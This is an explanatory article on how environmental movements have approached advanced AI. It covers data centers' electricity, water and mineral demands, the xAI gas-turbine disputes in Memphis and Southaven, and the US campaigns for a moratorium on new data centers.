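# Environmental movements and the debate over advanced AI

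## Background: how environmental movements came to concern themselves with AI

Environmental movements are the organizations, campaigns and writers that try to protect nature, the climate and the people whom pollution harms. Artificial intelligence (AI) was a marginal subject for them until the early 2020s. It became a major one in 2025 and 2026, when technology companies were rapidly putting up data centers (buildings full of computers) and people living nearby began to object. Some environmentalists also held views about AI that had little to do with data centers. Some hoped it would help against climate change, others thought people should refuse it, and a few saw it as a new form of life. "Advanced AI" here means the large general-purpose models that write text and software, make images and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on their own.

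### Who the movements are

An environmental organization is a non-profit body whose main purpose is to protect nature, the climate or people harmed by pollution. The oldest are conservation bodies, such as the Sierra Club (1892) and the National Audubon Society (1905), which defend wild land and species. American conservationists disagreed early on about what nature is for. Gifford Pinchot, the forester who advised Theodore Roosevelt, wanted experts to manage forests for the greatest lasting use. John Muir, who founded the Sierra Club, wanted wild places left alone, and the two men took opposite sides over a dam in Yosemite's Hetch Hetchy Valley. Part of that disagreement survives in arguments about AI, which some environmentalists see as a tool for managing the planet better, while others think the urge to manage the planet is the problem.

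Climate campaigns such as 350.org are younger and focus mostly on fossil fuels. Environmental justice groups, such as GreenLatinos and the Indigenous Environmental Network, argue that poor and minority communities get more than their share of the pollution and less of the benefit, and that these communities should have the deciding voice. Direct-action groups such as Extinction Rebellion and Earth First! block roads and occupy sites, sometimes illegally. Greenpeace fits several of these descriptions.

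Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), on pesticides, taught a generation to ask what an industry's product does after it leaves the factory. Aldo Leopold's *A Sand County Almanac* (1949) extended ethics to the land. Two later authors, the American climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the British scientist James Lovelock, matter more here because they wrote directly about intelligent machines and reached opposite conclusions. Lovelock also proposed the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things and their surroundings together keep Earth fit for life.

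Large environmental organizations took up AI late. Low (2026), in *How are environmental non-governmental organizations setting the agenda on artificial intelligence governance?*, found that the first to work on it were mostly small groups that also worked on digital rights, along with technology-minded employees of larger organizations. One of those employees worked at a branch where only two or three of about 150 staff spent any time on AI.

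### What AI needs from the physical world

AI models run on servers, which are computers stacked in racks inside a data center. In *Energy demand from AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, says data centers also contain storage, networking equipment, cooling systems, batteries and backup generators. Servers used for AI hold specialized chips, mainly graphics processing units, which do many simple calculations at the same time. People in the industry call their computing power "compute".

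Computing for AI takes electricity, and the largest data centers, known as hyperscale, draw from tens of megawatts to more than a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A company can have a data center working in two or three years, but power plants and transmission lines usually take longer. Some American developers are therefore planning to burn natural gas on site, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), and that is one reason climate groups took notice.

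Almost all of the electricity ends up as heat, which operators have to remove. A rack of the newest AI servers is about the size of a refrigerator, and the IEA compares its heat to that of 30 gas boilers. Many operators cool their buildings by evaporating water, which saves electricity but uses up water, often from the neighboring town's drinking supply. Others circulate liquid in a closed loop or rely on air, which saves water but can use more electricity. A company can therefore improve its water figures by using more electricity, or the reverse.

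Data centers also require land, both for the buildings and for the substations and power lines that serve them. Common Dreams' *Coalition of 115 Groups Calls for Immediate Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reports that developers are interested in thousands of acres of US public land.

Minerals are the least visible of AI's inputs. *Key Minerals in Data Centers Infographic* (2025), from the US Geological Survey (USGS), lists copper, tin, silver and gold in circuit boards; aluminum and copper in heat sinks; gallium, germanium and silicon in chips; and rare earths in the magnets of storage drives. The United States imports all the gallium and tantalum it uses, so any damage from mining and refining them occurs in other countries. Amoah, Brown and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI's Hidden Mineral Crisis* that AI will change mineral markets mainly through power infrastructure and electrical equipment,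 rather than through chips.

AI uses data centers for two activities, training and inference. Training builds a model by running thousands of chips for weeks or months, adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model predicts its training data well. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. It continues after training ends, for as long as people use the model, and grows with the number of users. Early carbon estimates for language models covered training, but *The IEA Weighs in*, a 2026 newsletter post, quotes the International Energy Agency's judgment that AI's energy use has "shifted decisively from training to inference". The two activities often use the same kinds of chips, so a campaign that blocks a data center cannot easily target only one of them.

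### What a frame does

Sociologists who study protest use the word "frame" for a selective account of what is wrong, who is to blame and what people should do about it. In *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, Benford and Snow (2000) divide framing into three tasks. The first is to identify the problem and who is to blame for it. The second, which they call "prognostic framing", is to propose a solution and a plan for achieving it. The third is to give people a reason to take part, which is a separate task because many people agree with a cause but don't act on it.

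In December 2025, the American advocacy group Food & Water Watch sent Congress a letter on behalf of more than 200 organizations that combined a diagnosis, a remedy and a call to act. *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025) argues that data centers for AI and cryptocurrency are increasing fossil fuel pollution, straining water supplies and pushing up electricity prices, and it blames a largely unregulated industry. It proposes a national moratorium, a temporary legal halt on approving and building new data centers until adequate rules exist. It urges members of Congress to join the signers because the problem is urgent, ranking the expansion among the biggest threats "of our generation" and describing the damage as already under way.

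Anyone framing a problem has to leave things out, and the signers did not discuss what AI might do for medicine or the electricity grid. A developer describing the same buildings would probably focus almost entirely on those benefits. Such omissions don't make a frame false. Benford and Snow treat a frame's credibility as whether its audience finds the evidence believable, which they separate from whether its claims are correct. Accurate figures are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a frame about water to persuade people.

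The groups that signed that letter would probably disagree on other issues, such as tax policy. They include local chapters of the Audubon Society and of the anglers' group Trout Unlimited, Extinction Rebellion's branch in Portland, Oregon, the ecosocialist working group of Seattle's Democratic Socialists, Americans for Financial Reform, the Property Rights and Pipeline Center, and a hiking club from Nassau County, New York. Many other signers, judging by their names, had formed to fight fracking, gas pipelines, nuclear plants or cryptocurrency mining, and they seem to have become concerned with AI as a new source of demand for things they already opposed.

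Part of the explanation is what Benford and Snow call frame bridging, which means joining two compatible frames that nobody has yet connected. They cite a proposal, from research on West German protest campaigns of the late 1980s, that a frame covering more problems can reach more kinds of group, provided the problems are plausibly related. The 2025 letter covers electricity bills and lost jobs as well as carbon, so a consumer group can sign it because of the bills. Environmental justice is also one of the few frames broad enough for several movements to borrow, and Low finds that it links digital, energy and climate concerns across the reports that environmental groups have written about AI.

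The proposed remedy, a halt "until" the rules are adequate, suits both groups that want stricter permits and groups that want no data centers at all, because neither has to say what would count as adequate. Signers of a second letter gave varied reasons in Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). A Pennsylvania physicians' group wanted time to assess the health effects, an Indiana consumer coalition attacked monopoly utilities, and GreenLatinos described data centers as part of a long history of dumping industry on communities of color.

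This kind of agreement can be fragile. Benford and Snow recount that groups in the nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s shared a fear of nuclear war but quarreled bitterly over its cause. Some blamed the defense industry, while others blamed capitalism, runaway technology, moral decline or one of the superpowers.

### AI safety and AI ethics

Environmentalists were not the first to worry about AI, and two older groups of critics had already divided much of the ground.

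AI safety is a field, and now also a movement, that works to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Its central fear is loss of control, meaning that developers might build systems that are more capable than people and have unintended aims, and then be unable to correct or stop them. The field also studies misuse, such as the use of AI to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Its members often speak of existential risk, which covers human extinction and any permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Much of the work is technical, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, but some is political and includes calls to slow or stop development. In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Critics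 object that many safety researchers work for the companies whose products worry them.

AI ethics studies the harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions about loans or policing, surveillance, badly paid labor and pollution. Environmental concerns entered the field fairly early. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, listed the energy use of language models among the reasons not to keep making them larger. The AI Now Institute, a research body critical of the technology industry, publishes policy advice on data centers and cites the three-year moratorium that Indigenous environmental groups want on tribal lands as a strong example. But an environmental campaigner told Low that civil-society meetings on AI had dealt with racial bias, inequality and even the collapse of democracy, and had given little attention to the climate.

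Some people work in both AI ethics and AI safety, but the two fields have often been on bad terms. Many in AI ethics consider talk of extinction a distraction that flatters AI companies by making their products sound all-powerful. People in AI safety usually reply that present harms are real and that a catastrophe would be irreversible.

### A short chronology

- 2010s: Greenpeace rates internet companies on the energy that powers their data centers. The 2017 edition bears the title *Clicking Clean*.
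- 2019: Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum publish the first widely cited estimates of the carbon that training a language model emits.
- 2022: Engine Room, a small digital-justice organization, publishes a review connecting digital rights with climate and environmental justice.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and a boom in data center construction follows.
- 2024: Friends of the Earth, Greenpeace and partners publish a joint report on the threats that AI poses to the climate.
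- February 2025: More than 130 organizations sign *Within Bounds*, a list of environmental demands for the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- April 2025: The IEA publishes its first special report on energy and AI.
- 2025: Capital spending by the largest technology companies passes $400 billion for the year, by the IEA's count.
- December 2025: Food & Water Watch and its allies ask Congress for a national moratorium on new data centers.
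- March 2026: Senator Bernie Sanders introduces a moratorium bill, which he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announce together.
- June 2026: More than 520 organizations repeat the request to Congress, and a national coalition forms to support local campaigns.
- November 2026: A coalition of 115 groups calls for an immediate moratorium on data centers on public lands.

### The main views

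Most of the campaigners in that chronology see AI as an extractive and polluting industry, and want to fight or regulate it like mining or oil. Other environmentalists see it as a tool against climate change that can help run power grids, monitor forests or find new materials; WWF's Swedish branch has published a report along these lines. McKibben and others in an older tradition argue that some technologies go too far in mastering nature and human beings, and that a society may decide it has enough. Lovelock and a few others have described AI as a possible next stage in the history of the living Earth.

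## AI as an extractive and polluting industry

Environmental justice campaigners argue that a handful of very rich AI companies take minerals from poor countries, electricity and water from towns that had little warning, and data from nearly everyone. The companies sell the resulting models around the world, while the pollution stays near the mines, chip factories and power plants. Campaigners call this extractivism, which means taking resources, data or labor from a place while its people bear the harm.

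AI could account for a small share of a country's emissions and still harm the neighborhood next to a gas plant that powers it. Such neighborhoods are often poor and often already have other heavy industry. A town might accept a polluting plant for the sake of medical research, but campaigners want the town to make that choice before construction starts.

### How critics built the case

Greenpeace first approached the subject through electricity use. Low classes the 2017 edition of Greenpeace's *Clicking Clean* ratings as naming and shaming, but its subtitle, *Who is winning the race to build a green internet?*, implies that a company could win, chiefly by buying renewable power.

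In 2019 Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum shifted attention from data centers to the models trained in them. They measured the power that chips drew while training several language models, scaled it up to the full training time, and multiplied by the average carbon content of American electricity. By their estimate, training BERT, then a leading model, emitted roughly as much carbon as one passenger's flight across the United States. An automated search through many possible model designs emitted about 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, nearly five times the lifetime emissions of an average American car. The car comparison became famous, but Google researchers who knew how the company had run that search later put its actual emissions 88 times lower, because Google had used more efficient chips and data centers and had searched with much smaller models. Both figures are now out of date, since today's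 models are far larger. The paper's more lasting effect was to get researchers to treat carbon emissions as something developers should measure and publish.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* added the question of who bears the environmental harm from large models. Bender, Gebru and colleagues observed that climate change threatens people in the Maldives and Sudan, while hardly anyone was building large models for speakers of Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. The paper gained a wide readership after Gebru left Google in a dispute over it. Gebru said she was fired, while Google said she had resigned.

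Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI*, also from 2021, brought mining into the debate. Crawford, who studies the social effects of technology, visited a lithium mine at Silver Peak, Nevada, and described AI as an industry that consumes minerals, cheap labor and personal data. Most lithium goes into batteries, mainly for cars, so the book is better at tracing the links between industries than at showing how much mining AI causes.

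The Engine Room's 2022 review gave digital rights groups and environmental groups a shared vocabulary. It distinguished "green extractivism", the mining of finite resources for supposedly green technology, from "data extractivism", the use of data about lands and people to keep extraction going. The first term is awkward for many environmentalists because solar panels and electric cars also require mining. In 2024 Climate Action Against Disinformation, a coalition that tracks false climate claims, worked with Friends of the Earth, Greenpeace and others on a report that added propaganda to the list of harms.

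The Green Screen Coalition's *Within Bounds*, the joint statement for the Paris summit of February 2025, combines most of these strands. Its fifteen demands cover fossil fuels, limits on computing, supply chains, public participation and disclosure. The signers reject carbon offsets, call nuclear power largely "a dangerous distraction", and ask governments for moratoria or caps on data centers' energy demand. One signer, Climate Change AI, promotes machine learning for climate work, so at least some signers seem to have read the statement as setting conditions on AI rather than rejecting it.

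### Minerals, chips, power and water

Mining may cause the worst harm, but AI's share of that harm is the hardest to establish. The Green Screen Coalition and its partners say that technology companies' demand for the cheapest raw materials leads to a race to the bottom, often with more violence at mining sites. AI's share is hard to separate out because a phone, a car and a server may all contain copper from the same mine. If Amoah and colleagues are right that AI affects mineral markets mainly through power lines and electrical equipment, counting the metal in chips misses most of the effect. Campaigners can fairly say that AI adds to demand for minerals from mines with bad records, but I know of no good estimate of how much it adds, and *Within Bounds* doesn't offer one.

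Chip factories use a lot of energy and water, and the signers want technology companies to run their whole supply chains on renewable power by 2030. They also want a legal right to repair hardware and a ban on designing it to fail early, since fewer servers need to be manufactured if each one lasts longer.

On electricity, the main dispute is whether a company's clean power is new. If a data center buys the output of a wind farm that was going to be built anyway, the company can report clean power, but other customers who would have used that power now get theirs from gas, and total emissions don't fall. The signers therefore demand renewable plants that were not already planned. One of Low's interviewees went further and wanted hourly proof that clean power from the same region matched the data center's use. Annual accounting lets a company count surplus solar power from July against gas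 it burned on a January night.

Governments can make the AI industry's environmental harm worse. The AI Now Institute cites an April 2025 order in which the Trump administration used growing demand from data centers to justify more coal mining.

Water use is also a local problem. *Within Bounds* says that data centers use millions of liters a day, often in drought-prone areas, and a national total can hide a severe shortage in one valley. The organizations in Low's study argue more generally that adding up impacts across a whole system lets developers overlook what happens at a particular site.

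### The gas turbines in Memphis

Air pollution is the most local of the harms, and regulators, courts and scientists have all addressed it in Memphis, Tennessee. In June 2024 the city's chamber of commerce unexpectedly announced that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would build a supercomputer there. The company, which is now part of SpaceX, put its Colossus data center in an industrial park in South Memphis and powered it with gas turbines that had no air permits. According to Fortune (2025), xAI also spent $35 million on a power substation and $80 million on a water recycling plant for the city.

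That August, two local groups and the Sierra Club objected in a letter to the county health department, *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits* (2024). They noted that ozone, or smog, had exceeded the federal limit in Memphis for three years running. County officials said the turbines needed no permit, although the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had long held the opposite, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit law firm, released thermal images of more than 30 turbines running. Wittenberg (2025), in *'How come I can't breathe?'*, put the number at 35, enough to power 280,000 homes, and reported that none had the pollution controls that federal rules typically require.

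The health department granted a permit for 15 turbines on July 2, 2025. A satellite image from the previous day showed at least 24 on the site, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). xAI said in a statement carried by WREG that its emission controls would make the facility "the lowest emitting of its kind in the country". The NAACP and a local group, Young, Gifted & Green, appealed the permit. The county's air pollution board rejected their appeal six to one in December, after what the Tri-State Defender described as a seven-hour, at times heated hearing. A month later, the EPA restated that such turbines need permits.

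xAI's second data center, Colossus 2, is in Memphis, but its power plant is across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. By the end of 2025 the company had installed 27 turbines there, again without permits. Mississippi's environmental regulator had told xAI that it needed no permits because the turbines sat on trailers, which made them "mobile", and would stay for less than a year, which made them temporary.

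In March 2026 the regulator approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines, and opponents appealed. The NAACP (2026) complained that the decisive hearing took place on Election Day, nearly three hours from the affected communities, and that officials had relied largely on xAI's own pollution modeling. It also said the permit lacked offsets (cuts at other nearby polluters), which state rules require where the air already fails federal smog standards. Memphis residents had the further grievance that the smoke could reach them from a state whose officials didn't answer to them.

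The NAACP also sued xAI in April 2026 over the 27 earlier turbines, under a Clean Air Act provision that lets private groups bring "citizen suits" to enforce pollution rules. The NAACP alleges that the turbines can generate at least 495 megawatts and could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). It wants the court to order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

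In June, the Justice Department sided with xAI and asked the court to dismiss the case, as Moon reported in *Justice Department backs xAI in NAACP lawsuit over data center pollution* (2026). Judge Debra Brown refused on October 19. According to *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) by Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, Brown found no "fairly possible" reading of the act that lets the government end a citizen suit on its own, but she allowed the department to join the case. The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that it can end the lawsuit, as Moltzen reported in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026).

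On October 30 Brown also rejected xAI's request for dismissal. The company had argued that it relied on the state regulator's advice. Brown accepted that the regulator had given the advice, but held that it did not bind the court and that the plant was not a mobile source under the federal rules. As of early November 2026 the case was continuing, and the court had not yet ruled on whether xAI broke the law. The government's argument matters to environmental groups elsewhere because several other American pollution laws allow citizen suits.

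The health evidence is more mixed than the legal record. In October Earthjustice said that the Southaven plant could emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, about three times the figure in the complaint. Both figures are potential emissions, which can be much higher than actual emissions. WPLN, a Nashville public radio station, reports that the turbines produce more nitrogen oxides than any other facility in Tennessee, Mississippi or Arkansas.

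At the request of TIME, researchers at the University of Tennessee compared satellite data from before and after June 2024 and found that average nitrogen dioxide in South Memphis had risen by 3%, and peak levels right around xAI's first data center by 79%. This comparison can't by itself separate xAI's effect from that of the weather or neighboring factories. According to The Daily Memphian's *Professor says xAI turbines don’t affect air quality if company’s claims are true*, Chunrong Jia, a professor at the University of Memphis, modeled the emissions and found no threat to local air quality, provided that xAI's figures were accurate. Modeling of two nearby neighborhoods, which The Mainstream (2025) summarizes, put the increase in fine particles at about 1%. The city's tests found no dangerous level of any of ten pollutants, but De Chant (2025), in *Air quality tests around xAI’s Memphis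 data center raise questions*, reported the objection that the tests left out an important pollutant.

These findings don't necessarily conflict. A large source can add a lot of pollution in the worst hours but little to the yearly average, and nitrogen oxides often turn into ozone miles downwind, where a monitor beside the fence would miss it. For the permanent Southaven plant, the best-known estimate is from a study that the NAACP calls independent, which forecasts $30 million to $44 million a year in health damage from fine particles.

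South Memphis had high rates of asthma before xAI arrived, so the turbines can't be the original cause. The Southern Environmental Law Center's clients have a better argument, which is that officials should have considered any new source of pollution together with what residents already breathe. The center says that neighborhoods there face cancer risks four times the national average. A 1% rise in particles is compatible with the clients' argument, but it makes claims of a health disaster at the first site look overstated.

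### Oil, propaganda and market power

AI can also raise emissions through what customers do with it. In 2019 ExxonMobil said that Microsoft's cloud and machine-learning tools could help it increase production in the Permian Basin, in Texas and New Mexico, by as much as 50,000 barrels a day by 2025. Burning that much oil would release roughly seven or eight million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which Microsoft would not have to count in its carbon accounts. Journalists and former Microsoft employees have since publicized such deals, and Google said in 2020 that it would stop building custom AI tools for oil and gas extraction. *Within Bounds* calls on every technology company to disclose these contracts immediately and end them.

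The damage is hard to estimate because that requires working out what would have happened otherwise. If ExxonMobil pumps more, prices dip and some other producer probably pumps less, so total output rises by less than ExxonMobil's increase. Oil companies also use similar software to find methane leaks. Without disclosure, nobody outside the industry can calculate the net effect properly, so the demand for disclosure is easier to defend than any particular estimate of the damage.

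The disinformation argument is newer and rests more on prediction. Climate Action Against Disinformation and its partners pointed out in 2024 that fossil fuel companies had paid for climate denial for decades, and argued that generative AI would make such campaigns easier, quicker and cheaper. They added that social media companies were losing interest in stopping them. They are surely right that AI makes text cheaper to produce. It is much less certain that more text will change more minds, since false claims about the climate were already common. AI can also weaken false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, found that a short conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average, though propagandists could presumably use the same persuasive ability to spread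 false claims.

Both complaints reflect a worry about who controls the technology. The AI Now Institute argues that building ever larger models was a choice, and one that suited the few firms able to pay for it. By its count, seven technology companies made up more than 30% of the S&P 500's value in 2025. It fears that they will become too big to fail, leaving the public to cover their bad investments through taxes and electricity bills. Smaller models may not solve this, because the same companies sell those too. The institute quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicting "exponentially more demand" as AI becomes more efficient. Economists call this a rebound effect, in which efficiency makes something cheaper and total use rises.

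For environmental groups, concentration in the AI industry also affects whether their other demands can succeed. People in Low's study complained that large AI companies help write the rules meant to restrain them, and that governments treat AI as a race, which leaves little room to ask how much computing a society needs.

### Precaution or experiment

Low's study shows how few people drew up these positions. Low interviewed staff at international organizations and small digital-rights groups in nine sessions of about an hour each, and analyzed eight reports published between 2017 and 2025. Low sorted this material into themes and mapped which organizations had worked together. The reports largely agree. At larger organizations, technology-minded employees led the work, and they typically offered the disclaimer that they were "just the tech person."

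Large organizations lagged for fairly ordinary reasons. Their technology staff had other projects, and the people who wrote office rules for chatbot use often had little contact with campaign planners. Research bodies such as the World Resources Institute wanted time for assessment first. Others waited for their peers. When one interviewee was drafting an AI strategy, a colleague insisted on a section about what other organizations were doing because that felt safer. Another interviewee thought that social media users punished any message more nuanced than a call to stop something. Smaller groups signed statements they had barely helped to write, which one interviewee considered a sign of immaturity.

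The sample is small, and Low found it partly by asking participants whom else to contact. Almost none of the interviewees could confirm that their organization had an official public position on AI. Some named many partners while others declined to, so a gap on the map may only reflect discretion. Low also openly hopes to help these organizations unite against the big AI companies. The journal received the paper in July 2025, before the American campaign against data centers took off, and the sample includes none of the local groups that fought xAI, so the finding that large organizations lag may already be dated.

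Low found a difference of emphasis within this small group of organizations. Beyond Fossil Fuels, Greenpeace, 350.org, the Green Web Foundation and the Green Screen Coalition lean toward precaution. They think that adopting AI tends to strengthen the companies that dominate it, and that hype will keep driving construction for some time, so regulators should act now. Friends of the Earth in England, Wales and Northern Ireland and the consulting cooperative We Are Open, which wrote a 2025 report together, lean more toward experimentation. They want campaigners and the public to try AI, learn what it is good for, and take some ownership of it before the big companies set all the norms.

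Much of the disagreement is about how much AI will grow. People who stress experiment tend to expect AI to settle into ordinary uses fairly soon. One interviewee suggested that there might be less AI than people think once users face its real costs. If that's right, heavy restrictions now would mostly keep campaigners from learning a useful skill, but if growth continues, learning to use the tools will do little about the power plants. The two sides can still cooperate. Friends of the Earth's branch, for example, signed *Within Bounds* along with the more cautious groups. None of the interviewees wanted to reject AI outright.

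### Does the case depend on AI being useless?

Some critics go further and say that AI pollutes while providing almost no benefit. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's *The AI Con* (2025) treats much of the industry as hype. The AI Now Institute was more cautious in 2025, calling the AI market's value to the public "unproven" and noting signs that gains from larger models might be slowing.

This claim is no longer accurate as a description of what the technology can do. By the end of 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades and often completing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. More than a billion people were using AI. The institute is right that benchmarks are a poor measure of social value. But critics can no longer assume that AI has no benefits, and now have to argue about which uses justify the resources and pollution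 involved, or about who benefits.

The claim that AI is useless never fit well with the rest of the case. AI has to work to help anyone find oil or write convincing propaganda, and a monopoly on it is worrying only if it has value, so those three arguments get stronger as AI improves. The complaints about Memphis hardly change, because fitting the turbines with filters and getting permits would have taken xAI some money and time without making its computers any less capable. The demands for disclosure, new renewable power and an early say for residents still apply for similar reasons.

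*Within Bounds* ranks schools, hospitals and households above unrestrained AI expansion when electricity is short. That argument loses some force once hospitals themselves rely on AI, because the ranking becomes harder to apply. It would still make sense to put a hospital's diagnostic software ahead of a generator of joke videos, but a utility usually sees the data center as a single large customer and can't tell which of the two it is powering.

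## The campaign to halt data centers

Most of the demands in *Within Bounds* were about how companies should build and power data centers. In October 2025, Food & Water Watch called on the United States to stop approving and building them. It was probably the first national organization to do so, by its own account in *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025). Eight months later, more than 500 groups were asking for a halt.

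### Why conditions stopped seeming enough

One reason for the campaign was doubt that data centers could run on clean power without taking it from other users. Yoder (2026), in *Climate Activists Take on a New Foe*, describes an auction at which Amazon outbid Puget Sound Energy, a utility in Washington state, for the output of an enormous solar farm in Oregon. Thomas Meyer of Food & Water Watch asked what that solar power would otherwise have run, and said Amazon had just shifted it "from one place to another". *Within Bounds* responds to the same concern by demanding additional solar and wind farms. The Oregon case supports that demand at least as well as it supports Meyer's opposition to data centers.

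Campaigners also argue that rules will come too late. Wenonah Hauter, who runs Food & Water Watch, said a halt was the only prudent way to examine the harm before it is done. A gas plant can run for decades, so a law passed after the building boom would do little about the plants already built.

In *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, the AI Now Institute recommends a temporary national halt, during which states, towns and utility regulators could write rules that apply everywhere. The institute argues that this is needed because a developer turned away by one district can go to the next, where the project affects people who breathe the same air and drink the same water.

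Climate activists also had political reasons to oppose data centers. The Green New Deal Network, a coalition of climate, labor and social justice groups, closed on the last day of 2025, when the administration in Washington was hostile and the public was more worried about the cost of living. Saul Levin, its director of campaigns, moved on to data centers. According to Yoder, a chat group that Levin had started for opponents grew to about 350 members in 40 states. Data centers gave these activists something they could win, because each one needs permits from local officials, and residents can argue with those officials in person. Members of one Seattle climate group had drinks and popcorn while they watched their city council debate a moratorium.

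### Four earlier fights

Campaigners in other countries had already tried to stop data centers, with mixed results. An article in Waging Nonviolence, a magazine about protest movements, describes several of these efforts from the campaigners' perspective.

In February 2021 Meta proposed a 200-megawatt data center on 410 acres of farmland outside Zeewolde, a Dutch town of about 22,000 people. It would have used at least twice as much electricity as the town. Residents also objected that officials had negotiated with Meta for two years while keeping its name out of public records. They organized a petition, and 20 Extinction Rebellion activists occupied the council building's public hall days before the vote. The council approved the project in December 2021.

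But the Dutch state owned part of the site, and campaigners' allies in parliament pressed ministers to use that ownership as leverage. Within months the government had paused new hyperscale projects, a party opposed to the data center had won the local elections, and the Senate had blocked the sale of the land. Meta gave up in July 2022. Protest made Zeewolde a national issue, but parliament could act because Meta needed state-owned land. The Netherlands later restricted data centers above 70 megawatts to two designated sites.

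Irish opponents had an early success in 2018, when Apple abandoned a $1 billion data center in Athenry after objectors challenged its approval up to the Supreme Court. The government responded with legislation that made large applications bypass local councils. Campaigners united behind a moratorium bill, but it was the grid operator that stopped offering new connections around Dublin in 2021, because it feared blackouts. The halt was an engineering decision, not a law, so campaigners had no legislation to defend when it lapsed in December 2025. Three groups, including Friends of the Earth Ireland, are now suing to overturn the rules that replaced it. Data centers used 23% of Ireland's electricity in 2025, up from 5% a decade earlier.

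In Chile, the dispute was over groundwater. A court ruled in 2024 that Google had not properly considered climate change when it assessed how a data center in Santiago's Cerrillos district would affect the city's overstretched aquifer. Google had to rethink the project. Tania Rodríguez, who founded the water rights group Mosacat, objected to losing water so that people in richer countries could "draw funny pictures" with AI.

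Campaigners in Uruguay had to go to court in 2022 to find out what Google was planning. They learned that the data center's cooling system would take 2 million gallons of drinking water a day from a supply already under severe strain. Google eventually went ahead with a smaller data center, but the campaigners got it to switch to cooling that does not use water, which may use more electricity.

### Two letters to Congress

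The December 2025 letter listed five harms. If the number of data centers tripled in five years, its signers wrote, the buildings would use as much electricity as about 30 million households and as much water as 18.5 million. Fossil fuels supply 56% of data centers' power. The signers also wrote that electricity rates had risen 21.3% between 2021 and 2024, and that AI might eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

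The letter's economic claims broadened its appeal but were less careful than some of its other claims. Food & Water Watch and its allies wrote that electricity rates had drastically outpaced inflation, "driven largely by" the construction of data centers. Electricity rates did rise faster than consumer prices in general, which rose by about 16% over the same years, but not drastically faster. Fuel costs and spending on power lines also pushed up bills. For the jobs figure, the signers relied on a prediction by an AI executive they did not name. That prediction depends on AI becoming very capable. Stopping construction is an indirect way to protect office workers, because a company can still replace them using an existing data center or one in another country.

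The letter of June 2026 had more than 520 signers from 48 states. It repeated the earlier language about fossil fuels, water, bills, lost jobs and economic concentration, but narrowed the proposed moratorium from all new data centers to new "hyperscale" ones, which would presumably spare a university's or hospital's server room. In its statement supporting the letter, GreenLatinos still asked for a moratorium on all new data centers.

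The newer signers included more groups that do not focus on the environment, such as Good Jobs First, which tracks public subsidies to companies, and the People's Action Institute. The signers' reasons had also broadened. MediaJustice, which works on race and technology, said developers disproportionately choose poor, rural and nonwhite communities. Third Act, a group for older Americans that Bill McKibben founded, cited democracy and energy costs as well as the climate. Food & Water Watch quoted its organizing director, Emily Wurth, as saying the country should consider "not how, but if" the industry can operate responsibly. Her position goes further than a pause to write better rules, because it allows that the industry may be unable to do so.

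The same day, Food & Water Watch and seven other organizations launched the Stop Data Centers Coalition to share information and resources with local campaigns and press for a national halt. Its slogan is "No New Data Centers!" In *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech's AI Data Centers* (2026), Food & Water Watch credits one member, Indiana's Citizens Action Coalition, with helping stop at least a dozen projects, and another with helping pass at least 17 local moratoria in North Carolina. By then Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez had also put the demand into a bill.

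The campaign's leaders are impatient with partial measures. Later in June, more than 200 groups urged Congress to reject the Ratepayer Protection Act. In *200+ Groups to Congress*, Mitch Jones of Food & Water Watch called the bill a handout to technology companies and a "false solution."

### Why the Sierra Club did not sign

Yoder noticed that the Sierra Club, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Nature Conservancy, three of the best-known American environmental organizations, had not signed the June letter. They had not signed in December either.

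The Sierra Club's national policy, *Data Centers*, calls for data centers to pay for all their own electricity, disclose their power and water use, and buy most of their power from renewable sources. The group would stop "bad projects" individually, such as those that put diesel generators in environmental justice communities or cause a utility to buy new gas plants. When the Sierra Club (2026) endorsed the New Jersey governor's plan for data centers in May, it said explicitly that it did not support a moratorium. It wanted the industry, not households, to bear the costs, and it did not want construction to move into marginalized communities or states with weak environmental rules.

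That last concern is a good argument against a halt in New Jersey alone, but a much weaker one against a national halt, which would also cover states with weak rules. The AI Now Institute makes nearly the same observation, that developers go elsewhere, but reaches the opposite conclusion.

Meyer gave Yoder a less flattering explanation, suggesting that large green groups tend to follow Democratic politicians, many of whom have welcomed data centers. Meyer is a campaigner speculating about groups that turned down the campaign, though the Sierra Club did praise a Democratic governor when it stated its position.

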